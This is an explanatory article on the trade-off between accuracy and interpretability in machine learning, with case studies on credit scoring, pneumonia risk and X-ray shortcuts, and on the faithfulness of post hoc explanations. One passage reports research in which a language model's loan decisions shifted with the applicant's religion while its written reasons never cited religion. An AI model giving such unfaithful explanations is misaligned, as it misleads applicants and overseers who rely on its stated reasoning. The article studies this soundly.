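# Accuracy versus interpretability in machine learning, and the faithfulness of post hoc explanations

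## What do accuracy, interpretability and post hoc explanation mean?

Machine learning makes a computer program from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. For loan decisions, for example, a training procedure searches for a rule that fits how past loans turned out. Researchers call this rule a model. Its accuracy is how well its predictions match the correct answers on examples not used in training. An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow directly how it turns inputs into outputs. A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, by a separate procedure or by the model itself.

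### A model that scores borrowers

A lender wants to know which applicants will repay. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, built a model to predict this with a South American telephone company. The company was moving prepaid customers to monthly bills, which in effect lent each of them about $30 a month. The data covered 7,068 customers. The features, the measurable facts that go into the model, came from phone records and included how many calls a customer made, at what hours and how regularly. The label, the answer to predict, was whether the customer paid. Customers more than 15 days late were counted as having defaulted, and 11% did. Learning from such pairs of features and labels is called supervised learning.

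One of the models they tried was a logistic regression, a common choice in credit scoring. It multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results along with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability of default between 0 and 1:

$$z = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A toy version with made-up weights uses two features, the number of late payments last year and the ratio of debt to income: $z = -3 + 0.8 \times \text{late payments} + 2 \times \text{debt ratio}$. An applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5 gets $z = -0.4$, which corresponds to a 40% risk of default. With no late payments, the same applicant's risk would be 12%.

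Training chooses the weights that make a quantity, called the training objective, as small or as large as possible. For logistic regression, this is usually the log loss. If the model predicts a default risk of $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$ for a customer who defaulted and $-\ln(1-p)$ for one who paid. For a customer who defaulted, a predicted risk of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a predicted risk of 10% gives a loss of 2.3. Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over all past customers is as low as possible. It uses no other criterion, such as whether the weights make sense to people.

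A flexible enough model can achieve a low penalty on past customers by fitting the quirks of the people it was trained on, so researchers test it on data they held back from training. Björkegren and Grissen split their customers at random into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They also needed a better score than the share of correct answers, because a model that predicted "will pay" for everybody would be right 89% of the time but useless to a lender. They used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen payer. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Their logistic regression scored 0.76.

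That number describes customers from the same source as the training data. When they trained the logistic regression on earlier customers and tested it on later ones, it scored about 0.60. Some of the drop may come from the shorter phone histories behind this second test, and they had only one later period to try. Still, the second test is closer to real lending, because a lender always trains on the past and lends in the future. A model can also score well on held-out data by using a wrong rule. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton gives an example in the 2018 version of his essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. If basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection of photographs, a model that labels every orange thing a basketball will do very well on held-out photographs from that collection.

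A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many, computed by units called neurons that are arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple step, such as turning negative values into zero. The resulting numbers are the network's activations. Training sets all the weights together. In a network for images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the early layers might come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, without anybody programming them to. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large neural network that predicts the next piece of text. It cuts a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer adds its own results to that list, and a last step converts the final list into a probability for every token in the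 vocabulary, as described in *NEAT* (2025), a paper on tracing concepts to neurons. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People usually speak of the accuracy of a loan model, but of the capability of systems with so many uses. The difficulty, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on what happens inside such networks, is that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

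### Transparency, and three ways to have it

The terminology in this area has never settled. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, recall a 2017 inquiry by Britain's House of Lords whose expert witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" more or less interchangeably. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, still offers the most useful distinction, between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. Such an explanation may be useful even if it doesn't reveal how the model works. Lipton concedes that the distinction is not absolute, since some post hoc methods try to establish what a model's parts do. He then separates three meanings of transparency, and a model can be transparent in one sense but not the others.

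The strictest sense of interpretability is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. A short decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, qualifies. For example, a loan officer can work on paper through a tree that asks whether an applicant has more than two late payments and, if not, whether their debt is above half of their income.

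Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, checked whether people can in fact do this. They recruited 1,000 people online and had each of them work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network by hand, with worksheets that required nothing beyond arithmetic. Then they changed the input slightly and asked for the new answer, this time without a fresh worksheet. Guessing would get half of the answers to each question right. Among the 930 people who passed an attention check and reported a real effort, the results were:

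| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Tiny neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The usual ranking holds up, but less firmly than is often assumed. On the original input, the gap between logistic regression and the network could have been due to chance. On the changed input, people did no better with the network than by guessing. Slack and colleagues suspect that people start to fail above roughly 100 elementary operations, but only their networks were that large, so the study doesn't separate the effect of size from that of model type.

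Decomposability is a weaker requirement. A person doesn't have to hold the whole model in mind, but must be able to say what each input, weight and step means. Lipton's example of a credit model comes from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which uses logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The model's features include debt ratio, the average age of a person's accounts and the number of late payments, and each feature's weight can be read as the strength of its link with repayment. This reading needs some care. Lipton points out that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because people who get vaccinated are often those most at risk.

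Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure, not the finished model. Training a logistic regression with a fixed set of features and the usual penalty on large weights provably leads to one best set of weights, so two analysts with the same data will get the same loan model. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and a different random starting point generally leads to different weights.

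Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models, including logistic regression, are interpretable and neural networks are not. For example, Björkegren and Grissen computed about 5,500 features per customer for their phone-record model. A logistic regression that used all of them would need about 11,000 multiplications and additions to score one person, which would take about 30 hours by hand at ten seconds a step. A neural network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of five neurons needs about 115 steps, or about 20 minutes. Björkegren and Grissen fitted a smaller model, using a search procedure that kept only some of the features. But the search ran from several starting points and kept whichever result fitted best, so logistic regression's guarantee of a single answer doesn't cover the whole procedure.

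The features are also hard to explain. One of the strongest single predictors of repayment was a ratio that compares the main rhythm in a customer's daily text messages with all the other rhythms in them. Björkegren and Grissen had a sensible reason for using such features, since someone whose phone use follows a monthly cycle may have a monthly salary. But a loan officer would probably struggle to explain the ratio's weight to a customer, especially when the model could have spread that weight across hundreds of related features.

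Simple models often need features like these to match the accuracy of more complex ones. In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) predicted diagnoses for 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit from 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose. Logistic regression on lightly processed hourly readings reached an AUC of 0.824 at best. It reached 0.847 only after they turned the measurements into 1,040 hand-made features, including slopes, percentiles and statistics on how often staff had skipped a test. A recurrent neural network, which reads a series step by step, scored 0.873 on the hourly readings plus a simple marker for each missing value. The network's inputs are easier to understand than the regression's, but its two layers of 128 memory cells are not, and nobody could run it by hand. The case shows only that a model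 being linear is little evidence that a person can follow it, because the number and meaning of its features also matter.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

A lender can also train whichever model predicts best, even if it isn't transparent, and explain its decisions afterwards, for instance by listing the features that counted most against an applicant. Lipton notes that this has the advantage of preserving predictive performance, because the model doesn't change. People explain themselves in much the same way, without access to the workings of their own brains. According to Madsen and colleagues, industry mostly uses post hoc explanation, including for loan assessment, partly because few companies have the expertise to design their own interpretable models.

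Such an explanation can be good in two senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a bank might train a text generator on reasons written by human loan officers and use it to explain the decisions of a separate scoring model. The text would sound like a loan officer's, but nothing in the generator's training would tie it to what the scoring model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right is no test of faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where decisions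 carry legal weight, since a judge or an applicant will act on it.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) found a language model giving explanations like that. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approve or reject synthetic loan applications and write out its reasoning. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and the model rejected one and approved the other. Both explanations focused on the same debt-to-income ratio. The model called it an insurmountable concern when rejecting the application, but said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when approving. Neither explanation mentioned religion as a factor, and a loan officer who read only one of them would have found nothing odd in it.

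One flipped decision could be chance, but across 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Chance would have flipped about as many decisions in each direction. The effect is small, and anyone who relied on the model's stated reasons would have missed it, because where the decision flipped, religion appeared as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses. Another language model wrote the altered applications, so some may have differed in more than religion, though a quality check removed the worst cases.

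A lender choosing a model therefore faces three questions. If a model predicts repayment well on held-out customers, why would anyone need to understand it? If the lender requires a model that people can understand, how much accuracy does it give up? And if the lender keeps the black box and explains its decisions afterwards, do the explanations accurately describe how the model makes them?

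## Why ask for interpretability when a model is already accurate?

Accuracy, the AUC and most other common measures of performance on held-out data require only the model's predictions and the correct answers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton infers from this that people who have seen a model's score and still want to know how the model works must care about something the score leaves out. On this view, people ask for interpretability because training and testing measure predictive performance, which doesn't fully capture the real consequences of using the model.

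People often say that they want to understand a model so that they can trust it. Lipton replies that if trust just means confidence in the predictions, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy. But people may also care about which cases the model gets wrong, and two models with the same accuracy can differ in this. Handing over the decision adds little risk if the model mostly fails where people fail too, but somebody should keep checking its work if it fails on cases that people find easy.

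Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) similarly argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem leaves out part of the goal. For example, a clinical system might choose treatments that best control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking them. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and plan around it, which they can't do for a goal they left out.

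Their account also implies that some systems need no explanation. They say explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and used the system long enough to rely on it. Their examples include ad servers, mail sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

### What a score can leave out

People sometimes use predictive models to look for causes. A medical researcher who finds that smoking predicts lung cancer wants to know whether quitting would help. The training objective rewards using any feature that correlates with the disease, whether or not it is a cause, so the model could also give a large weight to tobacco stains on the fingers.

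The data in deployment may also differ from the training data. Lipton's example is an online shop whose products and customers' tastes keep changing. The phone-record model of loan repayment may have had this problem, since it did much worse on later customers.

In other cases, using the model changes the outcomes it predicts. Lipton mentions crime forecasts that police use to decide where to patrol. If more officers in a neighbourhood record more offences there, the next forecast will lead police to send even more officers, and each forecast may look accurate when checked against the records.

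People can also game a score. A borrower can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. Lipton wrote in 2016 that such tricks don't change a person's ability to repay, but in the 2018 version he allowed that they may. If they don't, the score improves while the risk stays the same. Interpretability could make this worse, because borrowers who can see what raises their score will find it easier to game.

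Finally, some goals are hard to express as a number. An employer may want a hiring model to respect ethics and the law as well as predict productivity, but nobody has a formula for ethics that training could maximise. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that even a developer who builds in protections for particular groups may miss a bias they hadn't considered.

None of this proves that an interpretable model would solve the problem. Lipton (2017) points out in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that linear models don't separate essential correlations from spurious ones either, and don't account for fairness. The best-known evidence that a readable model can help comes from a study of pneumonia.

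### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The goal was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and, for them, safer. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

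The project also tried a method that learned readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the data because doctors considered these patients to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The hospital needed to know how patients would fare without treatment, but the records showed how they fared with it.

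A calculation with invented figures shows how an accurate model can do harm. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die if they stayed at home. The hospital plans to send home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. A model trained on the records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics, which matches the records perfectly, so the hospital sends them home. Out of every 1,000 asthmatics, 200 die instead of 50.

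Suppose a doctor corrects the model's figure for asthmatics to 20%. The hospital would then admit them, but the model's average log loss on held-out asthmatic patients would get worse:

$$\text{uncorrected: } -(0.05\ln 0.05 + 0.95\ln 0.95) \approx 0.20$$

$$\text{corrected: } -(0.05\ln 0.20 + 0.95\ln 0.80) \approx 0.29$$

Anyone who chose between the two models by their test scores would pick the one that would lead to more deaths. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would only make the 5% figure more certain. However, Caruana (2022) noted in a talk that a model with these patterns is good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict what will happen under normal care, but needs to be corrected before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

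The project's researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the same asthma pattern as the rule-based method. They could have dealt with that, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

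Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 features per patient and a death rate of about 11%. They trained a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and a doctor could delete or redraw it. But the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risks, which the original project had not recognised as a problem. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, the developers believe the old neural network had learned about chest pain and heart disease too. They hadn't known at the time because the rule-based method had produced no rules about either.

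The case is strong evidence that a readable model can expose a dangerous pattern, but parts of the account are inferred. Nobody looked inside the 1990s networks to confirm what they had learned. Caruana and colleagues only suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains the chest pain and lung disease results, and they recommend further investigation before anyone edits those terms. The graphs show which associations the model uses, but people still have to work out what causes them.

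### Spurious cues in X-rays

This kind of problem is harder to notice in images, because the features are unnamed pixels. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana for testing only. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but in only about 1% of those from the other two sources.

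A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading even for the two training sources. When Zech and colleagues tested them separately, the same network scored just 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. The combined score was higher because most images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from NIH, so a model can usually rank an image with pneumonia above one without it by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

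A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, helped by details such as the labels that mark left and right. This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used such details, so Zech and colleagues built training sets that contained equal numbers of patients from each hospital and the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on the held-out images but not in Indiana.

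That is good evidence that the network exploited the difference between the hospitals. The size of the drop is less certain, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC there was 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on data from a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital, though they did do worse at the other training hospital.

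As with Lipton's orange basketballs, a random split into training and test data can't reveal such a cue, because the cue is in both parts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes this point about standard validation in general, noting that average accuracy stays high throughout development but may fall sharply when the cue changes or disappears.

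### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the asthma and X-ray cases, a model that ignored the misleading pattern would score worse on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a different problem, in which a sound model would score just as well as an unsound one but nothing in the training procedure favours it. They call a procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. A request for two numbers that add up to 10 is underspecified in the same way, because nothing in it favours 5 and 5 over 1 and 9.

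D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by training many copies of the same network on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. They compared the copies on ordinary test photographs and on corrupted versions from the ImageNet-C benchmark. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points. ResNet-50 is a common image network, and BiT is a larger one pre-trained on far more images.

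| Test photographs | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

Image networks are already known to score lower on average when photographs are corrupted. The new finding is that copies with nearly the same scores on ordinary photographs differed more on corrupted ones, and much more on some kinds of corruption. Their ordinary scores did not reliably indicate which copies would do better on the corrupted photographs.

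The same thing happened with models closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera not in the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images from the new camera did not easily explain the difference.

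D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 copies of a language model called BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each copy was right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. They then tested the copies on sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer either to someone named by profession or to another person, and measured how closely the answers followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some copies relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. A developer who looked only at the accuracy scores could not have seen this difference.

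This matters for the trade-off with accuracy, because if a sound model is among those with the best test scores, choosing it doesn't mean accepting a lower score. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for the behaviour an application requires, and finding ways to steer training towards models that have it. They don't conclude that people should insist on interpretable models.

### Would better objectives, data or tests be enough?

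Developers could respond to a score that leaves something out by improving the score, but this may not remove the need to understand the model. Lipton suggests richer loss functions and performance measures. One example is cost-sensitive learning, which penalises some errors more than others. A hospital could count an unexpected death as far worse than an unnecessary admission. It would then admit more patients overall, but the model would still rank asthmatics as safer than average, since the records show that they are. Lipton also doubts that a change of method would solve problems such as fairness, where people struggle to define success.

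Krishnan (2020) takes the objection further in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. In her view, treating the black box itself as the problem makes interpretability the goal, when it is only one possible solution, and draws attention away from the others. She also doubts that explaining how a model works would justify its decisions, and compares this to a person who is asked for their reasons and describes how their neurons fire (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of her paper). Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept.

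She seems right that interpretability is a means to other ends, and that sometimes another means works better. Arcuschin and colleagues, for instance, found religious bias in loan decisions by comparing altered applications, not by reading the model's explanations. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a similarly practical view of medicine, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it may hinder checking that a model works for new patients, or hinder good decisions by the doctors who use it. The disagreement is then about which faults the other means can find.

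Some faults show up in testing even if nobody suspects a particular cause. Zech and colleagues didn't need to know about the labels on X-rays to see that their network did worse in Indiana, and a lender can always test on later customers. These tests take little effort relative to the faults they reveal, so there is little excuse for skipping them. But they require data from the new setting, and a good result applies only to the settings tested. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) also warns that when many different models fit the training data equally well, one of them may do well on new data by accident.

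Other faults appear only if the tester makes the right comparison. Averages hide a model's poor performance on one skin type or one kind of camera until somebody splits the results that way. Some methods automatically search for groups of examples with many errors, but *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that they identify the high-risk examples and don't aim to show which cue the model is using. Some newer testing methods do look for the cue, which makes testing a model hard to separate from inspecting it. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) used one of these methods and found that two image classifiers with high accuracy on a task involving glasses relied on quite different spurious patterns.

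The asthma pattern is the hardest case for the objection because it makes predictions more accurate on the hospital's past records, so no test on those records would expose it as a fault. Exposing it would take data on asthmatic patients with pneumonia who don't get intensive care, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients' care to collect such data is usually unethical. People can correct the model by hand only if they already suspect the problem. The 1990s researchers knew about the asthma pattern and worried about similar ones, but they didn't find the one for chest pain.

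Inspection also depends on somebody looking at a graph and realising that it is wrong. Spotting a fault this way is generally easier than thinking of it in advance, at least when the model is small. A doctor could read the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and they accept that experts can't examine that many carefully.

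Inspection can also find unsuspected faults in models without readable terms. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) examined a classifier that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease, was 88.6%. They used a post hoc method that highlights which parts of two images lead a network to treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 patients, it highlighted written annotations on the X-rays. The data came from two collections, and on the more varied one the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. A tester could also have found that figure by scoring each collection separately, but would have needed to know where each image came from and to think of splitting the data that way.

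The fault in their second example seems harder to find by ordinary testing. The model was a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compared a photograph of a product, pixel by pixel, with photographs of sound ones. It missed only 4% of defects, but the explanations showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background, where there were no defects. To test this, Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away, and the detector then missed 26% of defects. This experiment confirmed the fault directly, so the finding doesn't depend on whether the explanations were faithful. A factory could have made the same switch routinely, to improve image quality, with no reason to expect the detector to get worse.

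## Why would requiring interpretability lower accuracy?

A lender that only considers models its staff can follow may exclude the one that would have predicted best. This is the simplest reason to expect a loss of accuracy. But training rarely finds the best model available, and a wider range of models makes it more likely to produce one that fits only the past customers in the data. Restricting the range can therefore also improve predictions.

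### A smaller set of models

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out both effects without defining interpretability. They assume only that somebody can sort the available models into interpretable ones and the rest, and that training picks whichever permitted model makes the fewest errors on the training data. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of permitted models, $R(h)$ the error rate of a model $h$ on new cases from the same source, and $\hat h$ the model that training picks. Its error rate has two parts:

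$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h\in\mathcal H} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error is the error rate of the best permitted model. The estimation error is the extra error that results when the developer picks a different model, which happens because the training data are a limited sample.

Requiring interpretability replaces $\mathcal H$ with a smaller subset $\mathcal H_I$. The best model in $\mathcal H_I$ is also in $\mathcal H$, so it can't beat the best model in $\mathcal H$. The approximation error therefore rises or stays the same.

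Removing models can reduce the estimation error. Suppose every permitted model's error rate on the training data is within $g$ of its true error rate. The picked model's true error rate is then at most $g$ above its training error. Its training error is no higher than the best model's, which is at most $g$ above the best model's true error rate. The estimation error is therefore at most $2g$. Removing models can't increase the largest gap, so this limit falls or stays the same. The estimation error may also fall, though the argument doesn't guarantee it.

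Some invented figures show how the two effects combine:

| Data | Permitted models | Best achievable error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Interpretable only | 12% | 1 point | 13% |
| Little | All | 10% | 5 points | 15% |
| Much | Interpretable only | 12% | 0.1 points | 12.1% |
| Much | All | 10% | 1 point | 11% |

With little data, requiring interpretability lowers the error rate by 2 points, even though it rules out the best model. With a lot of data, it raises the error rate by 1.1 points, and the increase approaches 2 points as the amount of data grows.

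The amount of data needed to keep $g$ small depends on how flexible the models are. The standard limit on $g$ is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models could label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, $d$ is about the number of features. Björkegren and Grissen had about 5,500 features but only 7,068 customers, so for a linear model that used every feature, this limit would have guaranteed almost nothing.

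A smaller set of models can lose its advantage if the larger set contains a nearly perfect model. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the relevant limit then shrinks in proportion to $d/m$ instead of $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $d/m$ is 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 0.01% instead of 1%, ignoring constants. A requirement that rules out the nearly perfect model would both raise the approximation error and slow learning.

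The analysis also assumes that whether a model is classified as interpretable does not depend on the training data. A lender would violate this assumption by calling a model interpretable whenever a short rule reproduces the model's decisions on the customers in its training data. Dziugaite and colleagues leave open what happens in that case.

### When many models are equally good

The 2-point difference in the table is made up, and the real difference depends on the problem. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argue that it is often close to zero. They start from the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect in 2001 after a Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

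The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error $\hat L$ is within a small margin $\theta$ of the lowest:

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\hat L(f') + \theta\}$$

With $\theta = 0.01$, the Rashomon set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) cites work on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, where more than 1,000 small decision trees come within 1% of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the models in $\mathcal F$ that belong to the set.

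A large Rashomon set isn't enough to show that at least one of its models is probably simple. The argument also assumes that simple models can imitate complex ones well. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks that scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, and nobody could understand how any of them worked.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sketches the proof. Suppose that models are points in a space where similar ones lie close together, and that every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and everything within $\delta$ of it, then it also contains the nearby simple model, which is therefore about as accurate as the best. If the set has room for several non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$, each centred on a complex model, then each ball contains a different simple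 model.

The argument therefore depends on $\delta$. If simple models imitate complex ones only roughly, $\delta$ is large, and the set may have no room for a ball of that size. This is hard to check directly, so Semenova and colleagues suggest instead running several standard methods to see whether they score about the same. If they do, a search for a simple model may be worth the effort. But similar scores are fairly weak evidence. Parikh notes that on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, most reasonable methods succeed because the digits are easy to tell apart, and that such wide separation tends to make Rashomon sets smaller.

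### How noise makes room for simple models

A later paper, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tries to explain why Rashomon sets are often large. "Noise" in the title means that the features don't fully determine the outcome. For example, two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one later loses their job.

Semenova and colleagues begin by proving that several kinds of label noise make a model's score more variable. For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of cases and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, its error rate becomes $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 26\%$. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the variance for an error rate $e$ is $e(1-e)$, so it rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

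Higher variance should make training error a worse guide to error on new cases. The proof is weaker here, because it shows that an upper limit on the gap between the two errors grows with the variance, but not that the gap itself grows. In experiments on four datasets, though, the gap did widen as noise was added. A developer who notices this will usually switch to simpler models. When tree depth was chosen by testing on held-out data, noisier labels led to shallower decision trees.

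The last step is that simpler classes of models have larger Rashomon ratios. Semenova and colleagues proved this for complete decision trees of a fixed depth. The proof assumes, among other things, that every leaf of a good tree gets clearly more training cases right than wrong. They also observed the pattern across 19 datasets. In a separate experiment with trees of depth 4, they flipped up to 25% of the labels, and the number of good trees grew on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

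Arithmetic also supports the link. If two models have error rates of 10% and 12%, flipping 20% of the labels at random raises these to 26% and 27.2%. The difference shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. If the outcomes really are that random, the better model's advantage in practice is only 1.2 points, but if clerks recorded the outcomes wrongly, that model is still 2 points more accurate about what really happened.

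Another reason for caution is that a simpler class of models isn't necessarily one that people can follow. Semenova and colleagues found that noise also favours fewer trees in boosted ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees, but a somewhat smaller ensemble can still be a black box. A further reason is that some of the multiplicity may not last. According to Parikh, the part that comes from small samples shrinks as data accumulate, while the part that comes from unmeasured variables, or from training problems with several equally good solutions, remains. A lender with few records may therefore find that its simple model becomes less accurate than more complex ones as it collects more data.

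### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin, a computer scientist who also worked on the Rashomon papers, goes further. She argues that for most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes, very simple models perform about as well as black boxes. Breiman believed that accuracy generally requires complexity, and Rudin thinks this was because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and the trees produced by CART, a method he helped develop in 1984. A linear model of reoffending has to change its score by the same amount for every year of age, whereas a generalised additive model can show the risk falling and then levelling off, in a curve that people can still read.

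Rudin's case rests partly on her work, begun in 2007, predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. The records were messy and included dispatchers' typed notes and cable data going back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Because power engineers could discuss the logistic regression with her team, they helped find problems in the data and refine the task. Rudin credits this with improving accuracy overall. Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis leaves out this benefit because it takes the data as given.

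Rudin doesn't apply the argument to every problem, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate in vision and language. If a photograph contains a chair, the correct label is always "chair", so there is little noise to make many models equally good. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concedes that small Rashomon sets are easy to construct. Most real tabular datasets, however, seem to have large ones.

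Suppose the correct answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of ten yes-or-no features are present, and every combination is equally common. A decision tree that ignores even one feature is right only half the time, so a perfect tree needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations. Yet a person can state the rule in one sentence, so the accuracy lost by requiring interpretability depends on the form the model has to take.

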